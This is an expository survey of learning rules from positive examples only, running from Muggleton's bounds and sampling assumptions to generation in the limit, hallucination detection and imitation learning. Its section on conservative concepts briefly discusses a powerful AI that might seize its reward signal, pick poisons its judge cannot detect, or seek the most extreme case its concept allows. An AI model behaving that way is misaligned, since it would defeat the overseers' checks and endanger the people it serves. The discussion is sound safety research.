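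To bound the total error, Muggleton lists the rules in order and gives the *i*-th rule a prior proportional to 1/*i*². The learner considers roughly the first 0.6*m* rules and falls back on the bare list of examples if none of them fits. Its expected error is then at most

$$\frac{2.33 + 2\ln m}{m}.$$

For a similar learner that receives both positive and negative examples, the 2.33 in the bound becomes 1.51. With 100 examples, the bound is 11.5 per cent for the positive-only learner and 10.7 per cent for the learner that receives both kinds. With 1,000 examples, the bounds are 1.6 and 1.5 per cent. With ten examples, the positive-only bound is 69 per cent.

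Muggleton's class contains every finite set of cases and can also contain infinite ones, so it may be one that Gold's theorem rules out. The two results are compatible because Muggleton averages the error over targets drawn from the prior, so the learner may still do badly on a target that the prior makes very unlikely. Muggleton finds it worrying to assume that the learner knows the distribution from which the teacher picks.

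Muggleton tested the method with the program Progol on animal classification, illegal chess positions and a small English grammar, using training sets of between 5 and 1,280 examples. Accuracy stayed above the theoretical minimum in all three. Progol needed less data with positive examples alone than with a mixture of positive and negative examples for the animals and the grammar, but more for chess. In the grammar test, only about four random sentences in 10,000 were grammatical, so he changed the distribution to make half of them grammatical. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes a newer Bayesian method that also learns logical rules from positive examples alone.

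### How the examples were chosen

The size principle assumes **strong sampling**, in which someone draws the examples from the set that the rule accepts. Under **weak sampling**, the examples are chosen without regard to the rule, and someone then checks whether the rule accepts them. Suppose the player picks 16 at random from the 100 numbers and the program answers "yes". The player had a 1-in-100 chance of picking 16 whatever the rule, and 16 fits both "powers of two" and "even numbers". The likelihood ratio between these two rules is therefore 1, and it stays 1 if the player goes on to pick 8, 2 and 64 and the program answers "yes" each time. These examples rule out "odd numbers" but don't favour either of the other two rules.

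Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, consider mixtures of the two. Suppose each example comes from the rule's own set with probability *θ* and otherwise from all 100 numbers. Its likelihood under a fitting rule is then

$$\frac{\theta}{|h|} + \frac{1-\theta}{100}.$$

Four examples favour "powers of two" by about 1,200 to 1 if *θ* is one half, and by about 30 to 1 if *θ* is one tenth. A learner that only partly trusts the sampling still narrows its guess, but it needs more examples.

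Approved demonstrations can involve both kinds of sampling. Suppose the shop's manager reads a random selection of replies to shoe complaints and keeps the good ones. Discarding the bad replies leaves a random sample of the good ones, so strong sampling describes the replies. If the manager required only politeness, and half of all polite replies opened with an apology, ten approved replies would all open with one about once in 1,024 tries. If all ten do, the learner has good reason to think the shop wants apologies in such cases. But if the staff all copied one template, the replies aren't independent, and ten of them may give little more evidence than one.

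Weak sampling is the better assumption for the customers' messages, because the manager chose to look at shoe refunds before judging any replies. The examples contain no messages about late parcels because of that choice, so their absence is no evidence about how the shop wants staff to answer them. A learner that applied the size principle to the messages would generalise too narrowly, concluding that apologies belong only in replies about shoe refunds.

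A teacher who picks informative cases can convey a rule with fewer examples than random sampling needs. If the shop's refund rule is a rectangle of price and days, the teacher could show the cheapest pair returned on the earliest day that qualifies and the most expensive pair returned on the latest. A learner that knows the teacher picks extremes can draw the whole rectangle from these two cases, while the closure learner needs far more. However, a teacher may prefer typical cases, such as a £60 pair returned after a week. The examples then cluster in the middle, and a learner that takes them for a random sample will draw the rectangle too small. Managers who choose model replies for new staff may well pick typical cases, since unusual ones make poor introductions.

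### Experiments with people

People in the number game narrow their guesses roughly as the size principle predicts, though less sharply. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) shows that players who saw only 16 gave 64 about an even chance of fitting the rule. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, players were almost certain that the other powers of two fit and thought 23 extremely unlikely. They still considered 24 plausible, although the two-rule calculation gives it a probability of only 0.02 per cent. Players may have had other rules in mind or doubted that the program picks at random.

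Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) published a larger dataset of answers from 606 people to 255 sets of one to four numbers. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared these answers with a Bayesian model that considers both arithmetical rules and intervals such as "20 to 30". They measured the difference on a scale from 0, for identical answers, to 1. The model with the size principle scored 0.36. When they removed the size term, so that all fitting rules had the same likelihood, the score improved slightly to 0.33. Keeping the size term and tuning the model's preference for arithmetical rules improved the score to 0.30, but they report no tuned version without the size term. These results are clearer evidence that people weigh several rules at once than that they follow the size principle.

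Word learning provides another test. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) ran three experiments in which adults and children learned invented words such as "fep" from a few pictures. Some saw one Dalmatian labelled with the word and others saw three. They then chose which other pictures the word could name. Those who saw one Dalmatian often included other dogs, but those who saw three were less likely to. If "fep" meant any dog, three Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence.

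The effect depends on how experimenters present the pictures. Xu and Tenenbaum showed the three Dalmatians together. *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization* (2016) discusses a later experiment in which Spencer and colleagues showed the pictures one after another and found the reverse effect, with people including other dogs more often after three examples than after one. Lewis and Frank then ran 12 online experiments, published in 2018. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026), which reanalyses their data, counts 520 participants and 172,800 choices. Lewis and Frank found a large effect in the original direction with both kinds of presentation. But when participants did the three-example trials before the one-example trials, the effect disappeared if the pictures were shown together and reversed if they were shown one after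 another. The size principle alone doesn't predict that presentation or trial order would matter, because the likelihood is the same whatever order the examples arrive in.

People also seem to differ in how they think examples arise. In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues gave people a few positive cases on a single scale and asked how far the property extended along it. Most participants generalised as though they assumed a mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the mixture varied widely from person to person.

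### Few-shot generalisation in language models

Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the number game to five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, by listing a few numbers in the prompt and asking whether the same program would produce another number. They also built a version with cities, where Austin, Dallas and Houston, for example, fit both "cities in Texas" and "cities in the United States". They tested 146 sets of numbers and 181 sets of cities, and checked whether each model's answers came closer to the smallest rule that fit as the number of examples grew.

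None of the models showed strong evidence of the size principle when asked a plain question. They did not seem to lack the necessary facts, since their knowledge of the properties of the numbers and cities didn't explain the result. When the prompt listed those properties, such as that 64 is even and a power of two, the models began to favour smaller rules. GPT-4o's answers in the number game then agreed almost perfectly with people's. This suggests that the models could use the evidence but didn't consider the relevant rules without help.

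Bazigaran and Sohn found a different pattern in OpenAI's o1-mini. Given a single number, o1-mini rarely accepted any others, while people extended it both to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared an arithmetical property. With four examples, o1-mini came about as close to the Bayesian model as people did. Removing the size term from the Bayesian model increased its difference from o1-mini from 0.56 to 0.65. The closest match, with a difference of 0.42, was a version that ignored the prior and chose the rule with the highest likelihood. Such a learner sticks too closely to its examples, as with the bare list of four numbers.

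Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. They also put the examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuning.

### Absence as evidence in training

Linguists have studied a similar question about training itself. English speakers accept "Dad boiled the water" but not "Mom laughed the baby", and children learn the difference with little correction. Linguists call the absence of a form **indirect negative evidence** when a learner treats it as a reason to reject that form. They have proposed two ways this could work. Under **entrenchment**, every use of "laugh" in other sentences counts against "laughed the baby". Under **preemption**, only sentences such as "Mom made the baby laugh" count, where a speaker could have used the missing form but chose another.

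Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, added an invented verb to a training text of 100 million words. They trained new models on versions of the text in which the verb appeared up to 2,000 times in active sentences and never in the passive. They then measured how much less probable the verb's passive sentences were than matching active ones. The gap grew with the number of active sentences, as entrenchment predicts. But they also report that sentences with the new verb became more probable overall as the models saw it more often. The gap may therefore have grown because active sentences gained more probability than passive ones, without the passives becoming less probable.

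The same problem affects evidence for preemption. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested 14 models on pairs such as "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books". They measured surprisal, which is higher for less probable words. In Llama-2 7B, the unusual form's surprisal was 2.41 bits per word higher than the usual form's for verbs that strongly prefer one form, but only 0.33 bits higher for verbs that take both about equally. Across 80 verbs, these gaps correlated with human judgments at 0.79. The gap was 2.36 bits for 20 verbs with a clear competing form and 0.91 bits for 20 equally common verbs without one. Fine-tuning models on text with different frequencies of the competing forms shifted the gaps in the direction preemption predicts.

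Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to using the gap in surprisal as a measure. Suppose training lowers the surprisal of the usual sentence from 5 bits per word to 3, and that of the unusual one from 6 to 5.5. The gap widens from 1 bit per word to 2.5, even though the unusual sentence has also become more probable.

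Wang and colleagues therefore measured only the unusual sentence. They trained models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation between children and adults. For each of six verbs, they prepared two versions of the text. They removed sentences like "she made me laugh" from one version and the same number of the verb's other uses from the other. If preemption worked verb by verb, sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" should have been more probable in models trained without "made me laugh", but for most of the verbs they were less probable.

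The models seem to have treated "made me laugh" as evidence in favour of "laughed me". Wang and colleagues suggest that the models associated the two patterns because verbs such as "boil" appear in both. But when they removed all 7,452 sentences with the "made me laugh" pattern, across every verb, they found a generally weak effect in the direction of preemption. The study covers one kind of construction and one small model design, and some of the changes were tiny. "Smile", for instance, appeared in the relevant pattern only 15 times.

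*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) provides firmer evidence that language models use indirect evidence to extend a rule. It studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models. For each phenomenon, the researchers removed all sentences that showed it directly, then identified the 60,000 remaining sentences with the most influence on it. Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group, for every phenomenon and every model.

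There is comparatively little evidence that an absence counts against a particular form, and it comes from grammar. None of these experiments shows whether a model fine-tuned on approved replies would treat a missing kind of reply as disapproved. Leong and Linzen's invented verb could have appeared in the passive up to 2,000 times, whereas the shop has only ten replies, so an absence from them is weak evidence. If one approved reply in 20 were a refusal, ten random replies would contain no refusals about 60 per cent of the time.

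## Generating new acceptable outputs from examples

When a customer writes in, the shop's model has to produce only one acceptable reply, not list them all. This can be much easier than judging every possible reply, because the model can keep to replies that are clearly acceptable and doesn't have to classify the doubtful ones. Gold's learner and the closure learner had to judge every case. Some of the limits on what they can learn disappear when the task is only to generate replies.

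### Generation in the limit

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed the task in Gold's model from identifying a language to generating new strings from it. An adversary still presents the strings of a target language *K*, which comes from a numbered list of candidates, but the algorithm now outputs a string after each example. It **generates in the limit** if, from some point on, every output belongs to *K* and is not among the examples so far. Every language on the list is infinite, since the algorithm could otherwise run out of new strings. The algorithm can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, but it gets no feedback on its outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list, including lists for which no learner can identify the target language.

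For example, suppose each candidate language is an infinite sequence of integers with equal steps. Some sequences have a first term, such as 5, 8, 11, 14, ..., and others extend infinitely in both directions. No learner can identify these languages, because the adversary can keep revealing earlier terms. But an algorithm that has seen 5 and 8 can safely output 11. The step must divide 3, so every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains 11, 14 and all the later terms, which means these numbers lie in the closure of the examples.

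The closure doesn't always provide new outputs. Suppose each candidate also contains a finite number of stray integers, and the target consists of 10, 13, 16 and so on, plus the stray number 50. All the examples so far could be strays, so the closure contains only those examples. The algorithm can instead add the difference between the two largest examples to the largest. If these are 50 and 52, it outputs 54, which is wrong. Once 55 appears, the two largest are 52 and 55, and it correctly outputs 58. It makes no mistakes after that, although it can't detect that it has made its last one.

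The general algorithm must avoid candidates that are too large. If it used the first candidate on the list that fits the examples, it could get stuck on one that contains *K* and much else, because no example would ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore call a candidate **critical** if it fits the examples and is contained in every earlier candidate that fits them. At step *t*, the algorithm finds the last critical candidate among the first *t* and outputs a new string from it.

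This works because only finitely many candidates come before *K* on the list. Each one that doesn't contain all of *K* lacks some string of *K*, and stops fitting when that string appears. After some step, all the earlier candidates that still fit contain *K*, so *K* is critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside *K*. The algorithm therefore outputs only valid strings once it looks far enough down the list to include *K*, although it never identifies which candidate is *K*.

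If the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough, whichever candidate is the target and whatever order the examples come in. But this guarantee fails when someone else chooses the prompt. Suppose two possible policies agree about shoe refunds, but one requires an apology for a late parcel and the other forbids it. No number of shoe replies can show whether to apologise to a customer whose parcel is late. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can still succeed with prompts in the limit, provided every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. In the two-policy example, it succeeds because the adversary choosing the examples must eventually show a reply about a late parcel, a guarantee we don't have with the ten shoe replies.

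### Valid but narrow

The algorithm can satisfy Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition while producing only a small part of the target. Suppose the first candidate is the set of all positive whole numbers, and the candidates after it are *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and so on, where *A*ₙ contains the numbers from 1 to *n* and all the powers of two. The target is the first candidate, and the adversary shows 1 three times, then 2, 3, 4 and so on. After 10 appears, the last critical candidate is *A*₁₀, whose only members not yet shown are powers of two. After 11 appears, it is *A*₁₁, whose remaining members are also powers of two. The algorithm therefore outputs only powers of two, and there are just 20 of these among the first million numbers. It can't safely output 12 before the adversary shows it, because the target might be *A*₁₀ or *A*₁₁.

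Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this. They call a generator **consistent** if it eventually produces only new strings from *K*, and they count any string outside *K* as a hallucination. A generator has **breadth** if it can eventually produce all the strings of *K* that it hasn't seen. A program that only writes "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has almost no breadth. They prove that if no learner can identify the languages on a list, no generator from a large class can have both consistency and breadth on that list. The class includes every generator that writes one token at a time.

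In outline, the proof uses such a generator to build a learner that identifies *K*. At step *t*, the learner checks which of the first *t* possible strings the generator could produce and adds the examples. It then guesses the first candidate that contains exactly the same strings among those *t*. Each wrong candidate ahead of *K* differs from *K* on some string, so once the generator covers all of *K* and nothing else, the learner eventually rejects these candidates and settles on *K*. This contradicts the assumption that no learner can do this.

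The result also holds if the generator may miss a finite number of strings, provided its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. The original proof required a way to tell whether the generator could produce a given string. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju gave a list for which no generator succeeds, even without this requirement. A follow-up by Kalavasis and colleagues, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), extended this to every list that fails a variant of Angluin's tell-tale condition.

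These definitions ignore how likely each output is. An ordinary language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it counts as hallucinating even if it almost never writes anything false. Developers can avoid this only by preventing the model from choosing unlikely tokens. The theorem therefore concerns what a model could ever write, not how often a real model makes errors. Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples again remove the obstacle, allowing a generator to achieve both properties for every list.

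### How much a valid generator can cover

A generator that can't cover all of *K* may still cover a useful share of it. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, measures this share by **density**. The strings of *K* are numbered, and density is the fraction of the first *n* that the generator produces as *n* grows. An infinite set can have density zero, as the powers of two do among the whole numbers. A string counts only if the generator produces it before it appears as an example. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei's first algorithm guaranteed a density of at least 1/8. They later raised this to 1/2, which *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes as the best possible constant.

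No algorithm can guarantee more than half because the adversary can take strings before the generator produces them. Even if the generator knew *K*, the adversary could show one new string for each string the generator produced, and so take about half of them. If the generator produces nine strings after each example, the limit rises to nine tenths. The limit of one half is therefore partly due to the rules of the game, and a developer has less reason to worry about it if the examples don't use up outputs the model could have produced.

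A model with a density of one half might produce half of all acceptable replies but hardly any about hats. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, study a stricter measure, local density, which requires the generator to cover a minimum share of every sufficiently large region. If the strings lie along a line, a region is a stretch of consecutive strings. They show that the best achievable local density can be any number between zero and one half, depending on the list of candidates. For some lists, every valid generator has a local density of zero on some target.

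When outputs are points on a line, one generator can achieve the best local coverage of every target on its list. Kleinberg and Wei found that in a space of many dimensions, where language models commonly represent text, a generator with the best local coverage of one target may have to cover another less well. Its designer must then decide which possible targets matter more.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some lists, tolerating a few errors doesn't increase breadth, and leaves open whether it does for others. All of these guarantees concern the limit and the worst possible order of examples, so they don't predict how much a model could cover after seeing ten replies.

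### Why detecting bad outputs is harder

The shop might let its model write freely and use a second program to catch bad replies. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied such a detector in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector sees the strings of *K* one by one and can check whether the model could produce a given string. After each example, it judges whether everything the model could produce lies in *K*. It succeeds if, from some point on, its judgments are always right. They prove that a detector can succeed for exactly those lists of candidates from which a learner can identify *K*.

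A learner that has identified *K* can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's possible outputs with *K* string by string, since any hallucination will eventually turn up. Conversely, suppose a detector exists. At each step, the learner goes through the candidates that fit the examples, runs the detector on each one as if it were the model's set of possible outputs, and guesses the first one that passes. An example will eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of *K*, and the detector will eventually flag any candidate that contains all of *K* plus extra strings. The learner's guess therefore settles on *K*.

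No hallucination detector works for the powers-of-two list. Suppose the model can produce every positive whole number. If the examples cover the numbers up to 10 and then include only powers of two, the target is *A*₁₀ and the model hallucinates. If the examples continue with 11, 12 and so on, the model may be correct. As in Gold's proof, an adversary can show the next number each time the detector reports a hallucination, so the detector is wrong infinitely often. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm still generates valid strings for this list, so a generator can become reliable even though no program that sees only positive examples can check every generator.

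The multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on form a list of languages that meets Angluin's condition, so a detector exists for it by Karbasi and colleagues' theorem. They seem to be mistaken in giving it as another list without a detector.

With negative examples, a detector exists for every list. Suppose an expert labels every possible string as right or wrong, one after another. The detector reports a hallucination when it meets a string labelled "wrong" that the model could produce. If such a string exists, the expert will eventually reach it. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. But a shop that marks a hundred bad replies is far from labelling every possible one, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs in practice.

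### Many correct answers, one demonstration

Joshi and colleagues study a learner that receives a series of questions, each paired with one correct answer, and must produce a correct answer to every new question. They assume that a reward function *r* determines which answers are correct, with *r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* is a correct answer to *x* and 0 otherwise. The learner knows a finite class *R* of possible reward functions that includes the true one. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

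Supervised fine-tuning uses **maximum likelihood**, which chooses the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. This works well if the demonstrator's policy comes from a small known class. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail when only the class of reward functions is small.

Suppose the shop has either a strict rule that every reply must apologise or a lax rule that also allows a curt status line. The strict rule is the true one, so staff always apologise. The learner considers every policy that obeys either rule, including policies that respond differently to different messages. A policy that apologises for every message in the training data but answers all others with a status line obeys the lax rule and gives the data the highest possible likelihood. If nearly all future messages are new, this policy is almost always wrong. More examples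 don't help as long as enough messages remain unseen.

Limiting the learner to one policy per rule, which picks at random among the answers the rule accepts, can also fail. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 replies to a message and a false rule accepts 10. They share only one reply, the one staff always send. The false rule's policy gives that reply a probability of 1/10, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/11. After 50 examples, the false rule's likelihood is about 117 times the true rule's. The learner then picks among 10 replies, nine of which are wrong. The size principle leads to the wrong rule here because the staff don't choose at random.

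Joshi and colleagues' learner avoids this by looking for an answer that many of the remaining rules accept. It first gives each rule in *R* a weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer, and gives the answer with the highest total. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, it sets the weight of any rule that rejects that answer to zero, and doubles the weight of any rule that accepts it but rejects the learner's own answer. The other weights stay the same.

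Suppose a reply can open with an apology, a status line or thanks, and the learner considers four rules. The status line initially has a total weight of 3, the apology 2 and thanks 1, so the learner opens with a status line. Staff then show it an example reply that opens with an apology.

| Openings the rule accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Apology only (the true rule) | 1 | 2 |
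| Apology or status line | 1 | 1 |
| Status line only | 1 | 0 |
| Status line or thanks | 1 | 0 |

The apology now has a total weight of 3 and the status line has a weight of 1, so the learner outputs the apology next time. It doubled the weight of the true rule without being told that its status line was a mistake.

The total weight can never rise. The weight that doubling adds belongs to rules that accept the demonstrated answer but reject the learner's. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that accept its answer but reject the demonstrated one weigh at least as much. They drop to zero, which cancels the increase. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops, and it doubles with each mistake. After *M* mistakes its weight is 2 to the power *M*, which can't exceed the starting total |*R*|, the number of rules:

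$$2^{M} \le |R|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \log_2 |R|.$$

With 1,000 possible rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it gets. A simpler learner that takes a majority vote among the rules that fit can make hundreds.

Joshi and colleagues convert this into a guarantee for random samples. Suppose the questions are independent draws from one distribution and the demonstrator is always correct. To keep the error below *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the learner needs a number of examples of the order of

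$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log|R| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The number of correct answers per question doesn't appear in this expression. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the learner's accuracy still approaches the demonstrator's, but more slowly.

The guarantee for random samples covers only new questions from the same distribution. The limit on mistakes holds for any series of questions, but it requires staff to show a correct reply after each one. The learner must also keep a weight for every rule. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million reward functions, far too many to store a weight for each. The limit on mistakes would be 32 million. The result therefore shows how much information the examples contain, but doesn't give a practical way to train a language model.

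### Conservative concepts

In these theorems, narrow coverage is an unwanted result of staying valid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has proposed making a learner narrow on purpose. The online encyclopedia page *Conservative concept boundary*, on Arbital, describes a **conservative concept** as one that fits the examples, is simple, and covers as few cases as possible.

Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also includes −1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers only nine numbers. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and covers seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it just lists the examples and allows no new members.

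Yudkowsky's main example is a powerful AI system that has to make a burrito. The burrito must be safe to eat, but it can't be a molecule-for-molecule copy of an earlier one. The designer shows the system five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them needn't exclude poison, because none of the examples is poisonous. The designer could add a burrito with botulinum toxin, labelled as wrong, but the system might still use ricin. If the designer adds a burrito with ricin too, the system might use radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow rule based on five wholesome burritos would exclude all these poisons, as well as ones the designer never thought of.

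The concept has to cover burritos, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. Arbital therefore applies the concept to the system's model of what caused its camera images. Arbital also extends the idea to plans, so a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them even if it could build a burrito with tiny machines. If an unusual step had clear advantages, the system could ask a person to approve it.

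Arbital doesn't present this as a complete solution. A powerful system might search for the most extreme case its concept allows, and that case might be dangerous. One suggested remedy is to treat an option as unusual if it is the only permitted one with some property the system is looking for. Arbital notes that this might cause other problems, because any planned event is unusual in having been planned.

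### Christiano's objections

Christiano (2016), another AI alignment researcher, replied that the proposal mixes two cases. In the first, the designer hopes the system will extend "burrito" from the examples in the way people intend. Christiano considers this hopeless. In the second, there is a judge, a process that can determine whether an object is a burrito, given enough time, so the only remaining concern is that the system might be wrong about the judge's verdict.

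Christiano argues that the second case needs no special work on conservative concepts. Suppose the system gets a reward when the judge approves its burrito. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the system can earn the reward by making only things that fit the concept. A learner that tries to avoid mistakes therefore has a reason to be cautious without the designer building caution in.

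Yudkowsky answered that extending a few examples conservatively seems much easier than building such a judge, which might have to recognise every poison that people could detect with unlimited computing power. He also asked whether the system could take control of the reward signal, or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about.

Christiano's question is how powerful the judge has to be. If it needs to be only somewhat more powerful than the system that makes the burritos, the resources required are manageable. A judge that checks one burrito in a hundred can use 50 times the maker's resources on each check and still use only half as much overall. He thought this case was more likely but wasn't sure. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

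Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about where the missing information comes from. Yudkowsky's learner has only its examples and a preference for narrow rules. Christiano's learner can also receive low scores for its own attempts, so its training data is no longer positive-only. His argument that the learner will be cautious without extra work depends on those scores being accurate.

### Penalising volume

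In *Open-Category Classification*, Alex Turner connects conservative concepts to a standard problem in machine learning, building a classifier that labels an input "unknown" when it is unlike the training data. An ordinary cat classifier divides the space of all possible images into two huge regions, "cat" and "not cat". Most images in either region look like nothing in the training data. Turner wants the classifier to label nearly all of this space "unknown".

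He would do this by adding a volume penalty during training, based on the share of the space that the classifier assigns to known classes. Training would also penalise complexity and errors on the examples. The volume penalty would shrink the cat region, and the complexity penalty would keep it from shrinking to a contorted shape around individual pictures. The classifier might reject one odd cat if accepting it required a much larger region. If several cats like it appeared, the penalty for rejecting them would push the boundary outwards.

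The volume is hard to measure. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests, a program can calculate it exactly. For a neural network, there are far too many possible images to check, and random images would almost never look like cats. Turner suggests first compressing the images with an **autoencoder**, a network that learns to describe each image with a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from that list. A program could then search the smaller space for the edges of each region, though the computation needed still grows exponentially with the length of the list. He proposes experiments in very small spaces as a first test but reports none.

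### Close in which respects?

The closure learner never accepts a wrong case if the true rule is in its hypothesis class. A conservative concept has no such guarantee, because it depends on how the designer weighs simplicity against size and on which features describe a burrito. A designer might list 20 measurable features, such as weight, salt and cooking time, and accept a burrito only if each feature lies within the range of the five examples. If burritos vary at random, a sixth burrito has a two-thirds chance of falling within that range on any one feature. If the features are also independent, its chance of doing so on all 20 is only about three in 10,000, so the rule would reject nearly every ordinary burrito.

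This matters less for a system that only has to make one burrito. It can aim for the middle of every range and ignore the thousands of good burritos outside those ranges. As with generation in the limit, it doesn't need to know the exact boundary.

Values in the middle of the ranges may still be unsafe if the features interact. Suppose the cook sears beef for two minutes in one example and cooks chicken for 20 minutes in another. If the designer treats the kind of meat and the cooking time as separate features, the permitted region includes chicken seared for two minutes. Treating each combination as its own feature would exclude this, but also many harmless combinations that the five examples lack.

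Leaving out a feature can be worse. A fatal dose of botulinum toxin can weigh less than a milligram, so a description by weight, colour and main ingredients would miss it. If the amount of toxin is its own feature, five examples without toxin set the permitted range to zero. But a designer who thinks of listing the toxin could also have shown a poisoned burrito as a negative example, and the proposal was meant to avoid needing such a list.

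Arbital's version would take the features from the system's own model of the world, and Turner's from an autoencoder. In both cases training would determine the features, so the designer would have to check whether they include what matters for safety. If an autoencoder is trained only on safe burritos, nothing in its training leads it to represent botulinum toxin, so it may give a poisoned burrito the same description as a safe one.

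## Copying an expert's actions over many steps

For the learners described so far, one answer doesn't affect the next question. A robot's actions, however, change what it sees next. If its gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next camera image may show the gripper somewhere the expert never put it.

### How slips add up

Suppose the shop buys a robot arm to put returned shoes back in their boxes. Staff steer the arm through the task many times, in 100 steps each time, and an engineer trains a policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning. In the recorded positions, the policy makes a wrong movement 1 per cent of the time. Skilled operators rarely drop a shoe or miss the box, so the recordings show few recoveries from mistakes. After its first wrong movement, the arm is in an unfamiliar position and may keep making mistakes until the task ends.

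In the worst case it never recovers. The policy is then still on course at step *t* only if it has avoided slipping *t* times in a row, which has probability 0.99 to the power *t*. The expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37.$$

If the arm recovered immediately from every slip, the expected number would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. The policy is equally accurate on the recordings in both cases, so you can't tell them apart by testing it on held-out recordings. Roboticists call this growth of small errors **compounding error**.

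The number of wrong steps grows faster than the length of the task. If an arm has a 0.1 per cent chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, it makes on average about 4.9 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, nearly four times as many.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Let *T* be the number of steps, and let *ε* be the average probability that the learner departs from the expert's action in situations the expert meets. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost *J* of the learner's policy π̂ and the expert's policy π\* satisfy

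$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The probability of a slip somewhere in the run is at most *Tε*, and the slip can add at most *T* to the cost, so the bound is their product, *T*²*ε*. For the arm with a 0.1 per cent slip rate, the bound is 10, about twice the 4.9 in the worked example. With a 1 per cent slip rate it is 100, which is uninformative for a task of 100 steps. No bound that grows more slowly holds for every task, because in some tasks the cost grows with the square of the length.

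### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called **DAgger**, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. Staff steer the arm, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
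2. The policy steers the arm, mistakes included, and a computer records the positions it reaches.
3. Staff label each of those positions with the movement they would have made there.
4. The engineer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The engineer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over the controls part of the time, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

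The guarantee depends on how much harm one mistake can do. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to *uT*, one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where *ε*ₙ is the error of the best single policy on all the positions that the learner's policies reached, and *O*(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with *T*. If staff need at most three steps to correct any slip and *ε*ₙ is 1 per cent, the middle term is 3 for a task of 100 steps. But if the arm drops a glass, the expert can't undo the damage either. In that case *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks in general.

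DAgger's data are still positive-only, but they cover a wider range of situations. Collecting them takes a lot of work because someone has to label the new positions in every round, and letting a half-trained policy drive a car can be dangerous. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where mistakes are harmless, and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

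### When longer tasks need no extra recordings

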